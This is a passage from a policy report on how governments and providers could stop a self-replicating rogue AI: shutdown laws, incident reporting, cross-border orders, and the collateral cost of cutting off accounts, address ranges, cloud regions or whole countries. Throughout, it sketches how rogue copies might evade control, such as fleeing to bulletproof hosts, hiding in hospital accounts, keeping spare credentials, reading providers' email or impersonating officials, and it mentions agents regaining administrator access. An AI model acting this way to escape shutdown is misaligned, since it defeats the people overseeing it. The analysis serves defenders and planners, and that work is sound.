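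The AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build on. The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a strong threat to a company with a product to sell, but if the rogue copies run an open-weight model, taking down the download page gives the provider no control over them. The act also requires a business that uses a high-risk AI system to suspend it when it has reason to suspect a danger, but a business whose server has been hijacked may not know that it is running an AI.

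Korea's law comes closer to what defenders would need. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no institution exists to carry it out. Vietnam's authorities can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

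China's rules on generative AI are mainly about controlling information. Regulators can order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct violations or if the circumstances are serious. Rules from 2026 on AI services that imitate people require a company that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. China also has emergency powers that do not depend on an AI company. Its Cybersecurity Law permits the authorities, with the approval of the State Council, to restrict network communications in a particular region during a major security incident. Since November 2025, operators of critical systems have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. China could therefore order a regional cutoff more easily than the United States could, though this would disrupt many other users in order to stop a few machines.

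The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would create a more targeted power. It would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model, cut off access to it and suspend particular patterns of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. According to DW, the "switch" would be a set of technical processes that a company disables or slows down. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create national rules on auditing and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The Kill Switch Act partly supports their objection, since its measures do not cover servers, chips or electricity.

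Better laws might also achieve less than lawyers hope. In 632 of Perez's incidents, a stop would have been possible but nobody had the means or the authority, and 80% of these lacked legal authority. But of the 35 that involved autonomous systems, 30 lacked the technology instead. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about copies on servers. The incidents were also hard to classify. The two language models Perez used to sort them agreed on whether a stop was feasible only 60% of the time.

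### Who has to hear about it?

An authority can act only if someone tells it what has happened. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act generally allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 for a death and two for cases such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

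These deadlines are better suited to a faulty product than to a self-replicating AI. A population of AI copies that doubled every two days would grow by 41% in 24 hours and about 180-fold in 15 days. Perez adds that SB 53 does not tell the recipient of a report what to do with it, or ensure that the recipient has the expertise and legal power to intervene.

Many early signs of a rogue AI would not count as reportable incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also generally requires actual harm. SB 53 makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside a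 test designed to provoke it.

Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did the AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
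5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues modelled this on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. The fourth question would also help with a rogue AI, because investigators could assess a hundred small break-ins together if they shared a cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for combining incidents.

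The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used AI. Two led to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help, and three led to no international response. The only loss-of-control incident, in which an autonomous agent showed strategic misalignment, led only to an alert. That is a little worrying for a system meant to catch rogue AI early, though one case isn't enough to draw a conclusion. The researchers were also reviewing past incidents, with more time and information than an official would have on the first day.

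The third criterion doesn't clearly cover open-weight models. Their weights are already public and their developers never controlled other people's copies, so it isn't obvious that a self-replicating Qwen would count as either a leak or a loss of control. It might qualify only through the harm it caused, which would take longer to appear.

### Across borders

If a copy runs abroad, the traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another for help with a criminal case. A prosecutor sends the request to a central office at home, which passes it to its foreign counterpart. The counterpart checks it and hands it to a local prosecutor, who may need a court order. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil such requests. A prosecutor can request the seizure of a server as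 evidence, which would stop a copy running on it, but most requests are for records.

Governments have since created faster routes for data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. It also lets trusted foreign governments that have signed agreements with the US send orders directly to American companies, as Britain and Australia now do. Companies have up to 14 days to ask a court to cancel some orders for foreign customers' data.

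The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect in August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a service provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life or to critical infrastructure. Authorities can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a full request.

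Investigators can use these laws to obtain data, but not to shut anything down. A French prosecutor could learn within eight hours who had rented a German server, but would have no power under the regulation to make the German company turn it off. The data could still be very useful. Billing records might show other machines that the same account had rented, and connection logs might show where a copy had sent its weights. The order also alerts the provider to a problem, and an honest provider might then suspend the account under its own terms of service.

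Some hosts would not comply with an order to shut down an agent. In autumn 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on what it calls sovereign agents. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the danger as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go astray during a task. An agent trying to keep running would look for hosting that no authority could easily reach. Bulletproof hosting companies attract criminals by ignoring complaints and police requests, and some online markets let strangers rent out spare GPUs for cryptocurrency. The agent could also choose a host in a country that refuses to cooperate with the country investigating it.

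Even bulletproof hosts need buildings, though, and some of those buildings are in countries with effective police. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host. The same week, Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline after investigating for more than a year. A rogue AI would also need powerful GPUs, which are much scarcer than the cheap servers criminals use to send spam. Legitimate companies own most of these GPUs, so the supply beyond the reach of the law may be fairly small.

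### One order, four providers

Suppose the FBI has confirmed 40 copies of a rogue AI, ten at each of four hosting companies. The first is an American cloud provider. The second runs an American colocation data center and refuses to act without a court order. The third is in Germany and will cooperate with German police. The fourth ignores complaints, and its country answers foreign requests only through mutual legal assistance.

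| Host | What has to happen | Time in this example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud provider | It suspends the accounts under its own terms | 6 hours | Assumed. OpenAI took 5.6 hours to begin stopping its own agents after an alert |
| American data center | A judge orders the operator to disconnect the machines | 3 days | Assumed. The Exchange warrant came 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaws |
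| German company | The FBI convinces German police, who get the company to act | 7 days | Assumed |
| Uncooperative host | The local authorities approve a formal request | 10 months | Documented average for requests to the United States, assumed to apply here |

If the population doubles every two days and new copies stay with the same host, the ten copies in the American data center become 28 before the judge's order takes effect. An order listing only the original ten machines would miss the other 18, so the government would need to describe the target broadly enough to cover machines it had not yet found. Judges are rightly wary of broad orders, because innocent customers may own other machines in the same data center.

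By the end of the seventh day, three of the four companies have removed every copy they hosted. The fourth now has about 113, nearly three times as many as the FBI started with. If the population doubles every ten days instead, only 16 remain and the defenders have made real progress. Ten months is far too long in either case. In practice, the growth would end when the AI ran out of hardware or somebody found another way to stop it.

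Faster courts would help only briefly. If the first three companies had acted immediately, they would have stopped 75% of the copies, but the ten at the fourth host would have grown back to 40 in four days, or in 20 days with the slower doubling time. Most of the possible gain would come from stopping the copies in the fourth country. Diplomats might achieve more there than lawyers, and the network companies that connect the host to the internet might be able to cut it off.

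The example makes several assumptions that favor the defenders, including that they have a complete list of copies on the first day and that copies never move from one host to another. An AI that noticed its copies disappearing from the American cloud would have almost three days to leave the American data center and nearly a week to leave Germany.

### Would anyone wait for the law?

Officials facing a real threat to the country would hardly let a hospital system collapse while they looked for the right statute. The president could call the head of a data center company, who would very likely agree to help, and lawyers could argue about the legality afterwards. The June 2026 order supports this view. The government acted within days of Anthropic's public release, relying on a legal theory that experts still dispute, and the company complied.

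Colgan and colleagues accept the point for what they call a civilizational emergency, in which people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles. They are concerned instead with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Such a system does enough harm to justify a shutdown, but not enough for everybody to ignore the rules.

A policy of early action runs into the same difficulty sooner. Ten copies on rented servers may have hurt nobody yet, and the evidence may consist of some odd network traffic and a disputed opinion about which model produced it. Korea's emergency shutdown would not apply, because no life would be in imminent danger. An American judge would want more evidence. By the time the danger was obvious enough for officials to set the law aside, the copies might have doubled in number many times and spread to countries where a call from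 an American president would have little effect.

Informal orders also create a security problem. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks it to stop can be hijacked as easily as it can be halted. Similarly, if data center staff got used to cutting off customers after an urgent call, a rogue AI that could imitate an official's voice might get them to disconnect the defenders. Staff would need a way, set up in advance, to check who was calling and whether that person had the authority to give the order.

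Legislators can give an agency the power to act on early evidence. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe on the 12th and the United States on the 13th, before anyone had established the cause. The US aviation regulator could do this because Congress had already given it emergency powers, and airlines knew they had to obey. It also helped that two aircraft had crashed and that an airliner, unlike a self-replicating AI, can't be hidden or copied overnight.

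Courts may still object if an order is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government withdrew that order and issued a similar one. An order to switch off an entire data center because of a few suspect machines would be open to the same objection.

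Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that run AI infrastructure, including those that rent out computing power. Each order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. The order would expire soon unless the government showed it was still needed. If Congress passed such a law, the American data center in the example might act within hours instead of three days, but the law would not bind the German company or the uncooperative host.

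## What else goes down when an address range or a cloud service is cut off?

If a hosting company will not disconnect a rogue AI, defenders may still be able to cut off the address range, data center or cloud region it runs in. This also disconnects people who have nothing to do with the AI, usually far more than anyone expected.

### How bystanders lose service

Many websites share an internet address with other sites. Companies such as Cloudflare relay traffic between websites and their visitors to filter out attacks and speed up delivery. A visitor's browser connects to one of Cloudflare's addresses and then names the site it is requesting, so thousands of unrelated sites can use the same address. TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* quotes a Cloudflare executive as saying that some addresses have hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains behind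 them. An internet provider that blocks such an address blocks all of those sites.

Cloud customers also share machines, because providers divide large servers into what look like separate computers. The 119-gigabyte model in the Palisade tests needed two H100 chips, and a typical H100 server has eight. If a provider rented out such a server two chips at a time, switching it off to stop one copy of the model could interrupt three other customers' work.

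The hardest losses to predict come from services that rely on other services. A shop that rents nothing from a blocked cloud provider may still be unable to take payments because its payment company rents servers there. The shop's owner may never have heard of the provider, and defenders would not find the shop on the provider's customer list.

### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

A home computer's internet address often changes. A company called No-IP gives these computers fixed names and keeps track of their current addresses, a service known as dynamic DNS. People use it to reach their security cameras and home servers, but criminals also use it to control infected computers. In June 2014 Microsoft set out to stop two families of malware that relied heavily on No-IP. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company had detected the malware more than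 7.4 million times in a year. A federal court in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains without hearing from No-IP.

Microsoft had planned to cut off only the roughly 18,000 malicious names. Its own servers would answer all lookups for the 23 domains, divert those names and let the rest through. The servers took over on 30 June. According to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014), they could not handle the usual billions of queries a day, nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million websites and devices became unreachable. One customer commented that the outage had disabled cameras for checking on an infirm mother who lived alone. EFF, an American digital rights group, calculated that the seizure was 99.6% overbroad, which means Microsoft cut off about 275 innocent names for every malicious one.

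Microsoft admitted a technical error and returned the last domain on 3 July. Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that everyone should have been able to connect again by 4 July, four days after the seizure.

The operation disrupted a lot of crime, at least for a while. Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains* estimated that it had affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups that Kaspersky was tracking. It also hurt other defenders, because Kaspersky's analysts lost two former attack addresses that they had taken over and were using to identify and warn victims. Within about a year, one of the two malware families was back on No-IP's domains. *Life after the apocalypse for the Middle Eastern NJRat campaign* (Bhuyan and Anubhav, 2015) counted 5,038 malicious domains in three months and found that the malware's users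 were working harder to evade antivirus software.

No-IP argued that a phone call to its abuse team would have been enough. Microsoft said No-IP had done too little about numerous earlier reports, and told the court that a warning would let the criminals move elsewhere. EFF pointed out that this was a reason to keep the plan from the criminals, not from No-IP, and Microsoft later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. Deciding whether to warn a provider would be harder with a rogue AI, because the AI might be reading the provider's email.

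### Russia's pursuit of Telegram

In April 2018 a Russian court ordered the blocking of Telegram, a messaging app whose owners had refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram sent its traffic through Google's and Amazon's clouds instead, and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, began to block those. Bloomberg's *How Telegram Is Trying to Dodge Russia’s Service Ban* (2018) reported that within days the regulator had blocked 18 of the two companies' sub-networks, containing more than 15 million addresses. Roskomnadzor's head admitted that law-abiding companies were using some of those addresses.

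Telegram was back within a few hours, according to The Star's *Russia lifts ineffective ban on Telegram messaging app* (2020), and some government agencies kept their official accounts on it. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists dozens of other things that stopped working, including smart televisions, airline ticketing and card payments. Some dental scanners failed because they could not contact a cloud server to check their licences. Google's test for telling people from bots also failed, and an association of motor insurers that used it on its website sold only a quarter of its usual number of policies one day. After a video site turned the test off, spammers reportedly registered thousands of fake accounts.

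Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, and Meduza could not prove that the blocking had caused each failure. The damage also lasted longer than the initial campaign. Roskomnadzor gradually unblocked most of the addresses, but *In memoriam* (Pigman, 2020) found that about 650,000 were still on its list when it gave up blocking Telegram in June 2020. By then Telegram's Russian audience had doubled to 30 million.

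Russia's second attempt to block Telegram was more effective. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that in early April 2026 Telegram's availability fell to 5% for people without a VPN, a service that gets around blocks by relaying traffic through another computer. But at least 40% of Russian internet users had one. On 3 April card payments failed across the country, and the Moscow metro had to let passengers in without paying. Reuters' *Telegram's Durov says Russia triggered payment system problem by blocking VPNs* (2026) reports that Telegram's founder blamed the government's efforts to block VPNs, while LatestLY reports that the national card system blamed a technical fault at one bank. Officials who order a cutoff may therefore not know which failures it caused, even after it is over.

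Like Telegram, a rogue AI could rent cheap relay servers in large clouds and abandon each one when defenders blocked it. The expensive GPU machines running the model would stay where they were, and each new block would mostly hurt the cloud's other customers.

### Spain's match-day blocks

In December 2024 a court in Barcelona ordered Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses that pirates used to stream matches from LaLiga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025 and have continued into the 2026 season. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured their effects from January to June 2026 by checking which of 9.2 million popular domains used the blocked addresses.

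OONI, a nonprofit that monitors internet censorship, found that the blocks had affected 554,507 of the domains at some point. During most matches, providers blocked only 4 to 20 of the addresses that OONI was testing, but that affected more than 400,000 domains at once. The affected sites included those of Amnesty International, the UN refugee agency and the Australian Senate, as well as a British government site that teaches people about online security and a registry from which programmers download software for managing their servers.

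The number of uninvolved websites blocked depended mainly on who owned the address. On Cloudflare's main network, an average of 226 of the tested domains shared each blocked address. One address at the website builder Squarespace had 18,592. Amazon, which usually gives each customer separate addresses, averaged fewer than three per address.

Providers lifted the blocks soon after each match, but the interruptions added up. On Telefónica's network, OONI recorded 144 separate hours in which the blocks affected more than 400,000 domains. *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* (Bustos, 2026) describes a consultant who had lost access to his business for 115 hours. In November 2026 the blocks took down the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's own internet brand (Van der Sar, *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*). Cloudflare and a Spanish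 security association had appealed to the Constitutional Court, which rejected both appeals without considering their merits (ADSLZone, *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga*, 2026).

LaLiga says the blocks work as intended, and some viewers did lose their pirate streams. But pirates can move to new addresses, and viewers can use VPNs. In February 2026 LaLiga also obtained orders against two VPN companies, and providers still have to block hundreds of addresses every match weekend.

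Going by these figures, blocking the address of a copy on a rented GPU machine would often harm few people, because many of these machines would have their own addresses, as Amazon's customers do. A copy that communicated through Cloudflare would be much harder to isolate this way. In either case, the machine would keep running, and the copy could still reach any network that had not joined the block.

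### What it costs to lose a provider

Accidental outages better show what happens when a large provider disappears altogether. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' cloud region in northern Virginia erased the address record of an important database service. Engineers restored the record within about three hours, but the region needed about 15 hours to recover because many of Amazon's other services depended on the database. The outage took down Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the apps of several British banks thousands of miles away. The risk analysts CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

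The security company CrowdStrike caused more damage on 19 July 2024, when its faulty update crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, had crashed by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, as they had after McAfee's error in 2010. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

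The two estimates are not directly comparable, because CyberCube counted only insured losses. But they suggest that the $5 billion assumed earlier for a mistaken cutoff is realistic for a very severe outage, and perhaps too high for a regional one that engineers can repair remotely.

A deliberate cutoff could easily last longer than Amazon's outage, because defenders would want to keep the region offline until they had found the rogue AI's copies, whereas Amazon's engineers were trying to restore service from the start. OpenAI took six days to find the last version of one family of models on its own hardware. Defenders could reduce the harm by warning hospitals and banks in advance, but a warning that reached thousands of organisations would probably reach the rogue AI too.

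### When the repairs cause the outage

Defenders would also have to patch the security holes that a rogue AI had used, on as many machines as possible, before it returned. Rushed patching may have contributed to a series of American outages in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that an internal network at the National Security Agency went down on 17 November. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed this to patching. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some systems did not restart properly after staff installed the fixes. The agency said only that the network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

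Not every outage that month fits this explanation. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft traced part of its trouble to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A trial of a few hours would probably have missed a defect that took months to appear.

Former security officials warn that pressure to patch quickly makes downtime more likely (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Waiting is also risky, because attackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, according to a Google report cited by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Once a patch is public, a rogue AI could do the same and attack every machine that has not yet installed it.

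### From one credential to a whole region

Larger cuts generally harm more people but require less exact knowledge of where the copies are.

| What defenders cut | Who else loses service | What defenders must know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | Legitimate software that uses the same key | Every key the copy holds | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created |
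| One account | The customer and everyone who relies on it | Which account is rogue | Railway, with over 3 million users, was offline for about 8 hours |
| One address range | Every service that uses those addresses | Which network the copy uses | Russia blocked over 15 million addresses, some for two years |
| One data center | Every customer with machines there | Which building the copy is in | A 2021 fire at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg took about 3.6 million websites offline |
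| One cloud region | Every customer there, and services elsewhere that depend on them | Roughly where the copies are | Amazon's region in Virginia took about 15 hours to recover |

The size of a cut is only a rough guide to the damage. Suspending one account, Railway's, affected far more people than blocking a typical Amazon address would. Defenders should therefore find out who depends on a target before cutting it off, although they will miss some because of hidden dependencies.

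### The price of a narrow cut

Defenders could avoid most of this harm by suspending only the rogue accounts. They should do so when they know which accounts those are and the provider cooperates, because a broad cutoff would harm many more people without stopping any additional copies.

In practice, defenders will rarely have a complete list of the accounts a rogue AI is using. Suppose a cloud region has 10,000 customer accounts, and the AI runs one copy in each of 100 of them. If defenders suspend the 90 they have identified, they harm no innocent customers, but a population that doubles every two days recovers in about a week. If they also suspend every account that looks suspicious, they might catch nine of the other ten copies, along with 99 (1%) of the 9,900 innocent customers. The population then needs about 13 days to recover. To be sure of stopping the last copy, they would have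 to cut off the whole region, including every innocent customer.

That might be worthwhile if the region contained every copy. But if another 100 copies were running elsewhere, cutting off the region would stop only half of them, and the population would recover in two days. Suspending only the 90 known accounts would set it back by about 1.7 days, so defenders would have disconnected 9,900 innocent customers to gain less than seven hours. A broad cutoff also requires good information, because defenders have to know that few copies are outside it.

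A rogue AI could make narrow cuts harder by hiding in accounts that defenders would hesitate to suspend, such as a hospital's. It could also keep spare credentials, as OpenAI's agents did when they regained administrator access with keys from earlier attacks. Even an accurate list of targets is not enough to keep a cut narrow. In the No-IP case, Microsoft had such a list but took control of 23 whole domains and relied on a filter that failed. No-IP could have removed the malicious names one at a time.

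After a broad cutoff, defenders still have to identify the rogue accounts. If they disconnect a region's network, the copies inside keep running and can resume spreading when the connection returns. If they cut the power, the weights remain on the disks. Unless defenders find the copies before restoring service, the outage will only delay the spread.

The value of that delay depends heavily on the doubling time. In 15 hours, the length of Amazon's outage, 100 copies that doubled every two days would grow to about 124. If they doubled every hour and did not run out of machines, their number would grow more than 30,000-fold, and even a very disruptive pause could be worthwhile.

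## What have deliberate internet shutdowns cost, and did they work?

The largest cutoffs on record are internet shutdowns, in which a government deliberately cuts or cripples access across a region or a whole country. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the digital rights group Access Now, records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Many were much smaller than a national blackout, such as regional cuts and blocks on particular platforms. One of these blocks, Nepal's ban on 26 social media services, set off such large protests that the government lifted it after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

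Wars and protests triggered most of the 313 shutdowns. None was meant to stop a program from spreading, so they are only indirect evidence about a rogue AI. But they show how quickly and completely a state can disconnect a country, and what happens to the people in it.

### How a government disconnects a country

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, using a common set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and the neighbours pass the announcement on. If a network withdraws its announcements, routers elsewhere no longer have a route to its addresses. A government can therefore disconnect a country without cutting any cables, by ordering network operators to withdraw their announcements.

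Operators can also leave the routes in place and discard the traffic, which is harder to detect from outside. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues) reports that Libya used both methods in 2011. On the second night of its shutdowns, the routes came back after about an hour, but traffic did not return until morning. Tanzania seems to have relied mainly on discarding traffic during its October 2025 election, when traffic fell by more than 90% but most routes stayed up (TelcoNews reports only small drops in announced addresses). A milder method is to throttle connections, slowing them until video and large files become impractical, though short messages may still get through.

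The speed of a shutdown depends on how many companies have to obey. In 2011, Egypt had only a few large operators with international connections, and most of its undersea cables led to a single exchange owned by the state-controlled telephone company. An analyst quoted in Network Computing's *Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* also pointed to the regulator's tight control over companies that needed its licences. Libya had two undersea cables and one dominant state operator. In a country with hundreds of independent operators, the government would have to contact many more companies, even if the law clearly allowed it to order a shutdown. US law does not clearly allow this.

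### Egypt, 2011

Egypt went offline on the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak. At 20:00 GMT, routers around the world had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. About 2,500 of these disappeared in the 20 minutes after 22:12, and by 23:30 only 176 (6%) were left. The shutdown lasted more than five days. On 2 February, more than 2,500 blocks came back in under half an hour.

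One provider stayed online for the first four days. Converge Digest's *Renesys* (2011) identifies it as Noor, which served several banks and the stock exchange. Observers guessed that the government had spared it for that reason. Noor went down too on 31 January.

The shutdown failed politically. The protests continued, and Dainotti and colleagues think the shutdown may have brought more people onto the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

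The same researchers also recorded what infected computers in Egypt did during the shutdown, which is more relevant to a rogue AI. They monitored a large range of unused internet addresses, which nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so much of the traffic reaching them comes from malware looking for victims. Egyptian computers that appeared to have the Conficker worm kept sending such traffic throughout the shutdown. A few were on networks that were still connected. Others could send messages but not receive any, because withdrawing a network's routes does not always stop its outgoing traffic. A worm on such a network keeps trying to spread but can't complete a break-in, because that requires a reply from the victim.

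Computers in a botnet, which wait for orders from a controller, behaved differently. On 31 January a botnet began a coordinated scan from thousands of machines around the world. Its computers in Egypt missed the start because the shutdown had cut them off from the controller. They were still infected, though, and joined the scan soon after the connection returned.

### Afghanistan, 2025

The Taliban began cutting fibre-optic connections in Balkh province on 15 September 2025, saying they wanted to "prevent vice", and soon extended the ban to other provinces. At 5 p.m. on 29 September they cut off the whole country. Belson (2025), in *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*, used Cloudflare data to show that two thirds of the country's announced address space vanished in the first 20 minutes, and web traffic fell to zero. By the end of the day, only eight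 small blocks of addresses remained out of 604.

The Taliban had earlier restored connections in some provinces for banks, customs offices and other favoured users, but the national shutdown was much less selective. Mobile phones also stopped working, because their networks relied on the same fibre as the internet. According to AFP's *UN calls on Taliban to restore internet* (2025), banking systems froze, and Kabul airport cancelled all its flights on 30 September. Government offices could not process passports, and the police resorted to radios and messengers on motorcycles.

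UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, interviewed 111 people about the shutdown for its report *Out of reach* (2025). Healthcare workers in three provinces linked the shutdown to the deaths of nine children. In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night because an understaffed hospital could not call in more doctors. Three children died in Zabul because staff could not reach relatives to fetch blood from the blood bank. In Laghman, a pregnant woman with severe bleeding waited hours for an ambulance because nobody could phone for one, and her baby died. These are the workers' own judgements, and some of the children might have died anyway. But the interviews covered only a tiny fraction of the country's hospitals, so they may have missed other deaths.

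The authorities gave no reason for the national shutdown, so rumours spread that American troops had landed or that there had been a coup. People who could afford it rushed to stock up on food. A government that disconnected its country to stop a rogue AI would face the same confusion, having just cut off its main means of explaining the shutdown.

Service in Afghanistan returned after about 48 hours, again without explanation. Madory (2025) says in *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”* that the real target was online education for girls and women. If so, the shutdown worked for the two or three days that lessons stopped.

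### Iran, 2026

Iran kept its people offline for much longer. The first shutdown of the year began on 8 January, during nationwide protests, and lasted about 20 days, although Cloudflare (2026) saw access return briefly on 21 and 25 January. The second began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted about 88 days for ordinary users, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* (2026). NIAC's *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout* (2026) reports that Iranians had meaningful access to the global internet on at most 30 of the year's first 118 days.

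During the second shutdown, connections to the outside world ran at about 1% of their pre-war level, but people could still open domestic websites on Iran's national network. AFP's *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026) reports that this network worked throughout the war. SBS (2026) describes it as slow, with a few basic services and state-controlled news and messaging. The network probably explains much of why Iran's shutdown lasted 88 days and Afghanistan's only two, since a government can keep its people off the global internet for longer if some domestic services still work.

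The harm was still severe. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) describes lost jobs, closed online businesses and a woman in Tehran who could barely speak to her sons abroad for months. The January shutdown also helped hide a massacre. By 12 February, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings during the unrest. When access returned in late May, it was slow and heavily filtered. ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) concluded on 5 June that the country was still far from fully online.

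### What does a day offline cost?

The best-known estimate is the OECD's figure of $90 million for Egypt's five-day shutdown. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reports that the blocked services made up 3% to 4% of the economy and that the country lost $18 million a day. Egypt's output in 2010 was about $219 billion, or $600 million a day, and 3% of that is $18 million. At 4%, the five-day total would have been $120 million, so the OECD seems to have used the bottom of its range.

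The OECD called its figure a minimum. It included only the revenue lost by telephone and internet companies. CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) notes that it left out online shops, tourism and call centres. If a tenth of the economy had stopped instead of 3%, the same calculation would give $300 million.

Later estimates mostly elaborate on this approach. Roughly, they multiply a country's daily output by the number of days, the share of the economy that depends on the internet and, for a regional shutdown, the share of the country affected. Brookings (2016) built on the Egyptian estimate in a wider study, which put the cost of 81 shutdowns between July 2015 and June 2016 at over $2.4 billion, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. The monitoring group NetBlocks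 has since put a similar method into an online calculator that lets anyone choose a country, a type of shutdown and a duration. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, uses the calculator for its annual totals and estimated a cost of $7.69 billion for 2024.

These totals look more precise than they are. They are directly proportional to the share of the economy that depends on the internet, which is hard to measure. Sources can also disagree about how long a shutdown lasted. New Lines Magazine counts about seven days for Iran's January shutdown, while NIAC counts about 20, which would nearly triple the estimated cost. Some sales counted as lost are only postponed, which makes the estimates too high. A shutdown's effects are also hard to separate from those of the crisis around it. Al Jazeera's *Frustration grows as Iran's wartime internet shutdown breaks grim record* (2026) reported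 an estimate of tens of millions of dollars a day in direct damage to Iran, but the country was also at war.

The most serious omission is harm to people. At the OECD's rate of 3% of daily GDP, the two-day shutdown would have cost Afghanistan's economy, which produces roughly $17 billion a year, less than $3 million. That figure does not count the harm to the nine children.

Rich countries would lose far more money in a shutdown. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) estimated that a complete shutdown costs a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, and a poorly connected one $0.6 million. At the higher rate, the United States would lose about $800 million a day. This estimate is probably much too low, because CrowdStrike's faulty update cost large American companies several times as much without taking the internet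 down.

Even on Deloitte's figures, six days offline would cost the United States about $5 billion, as much as the cutoff considered earlier. Spending that much to prevent a $50 billion loss requires 9% confidence in the alarm. A shutdown as long as Iran's second one would cost about $70 billion and require almost 60% confidence. Both percentages assume that the shutdown would prevent the loss.

### What got through

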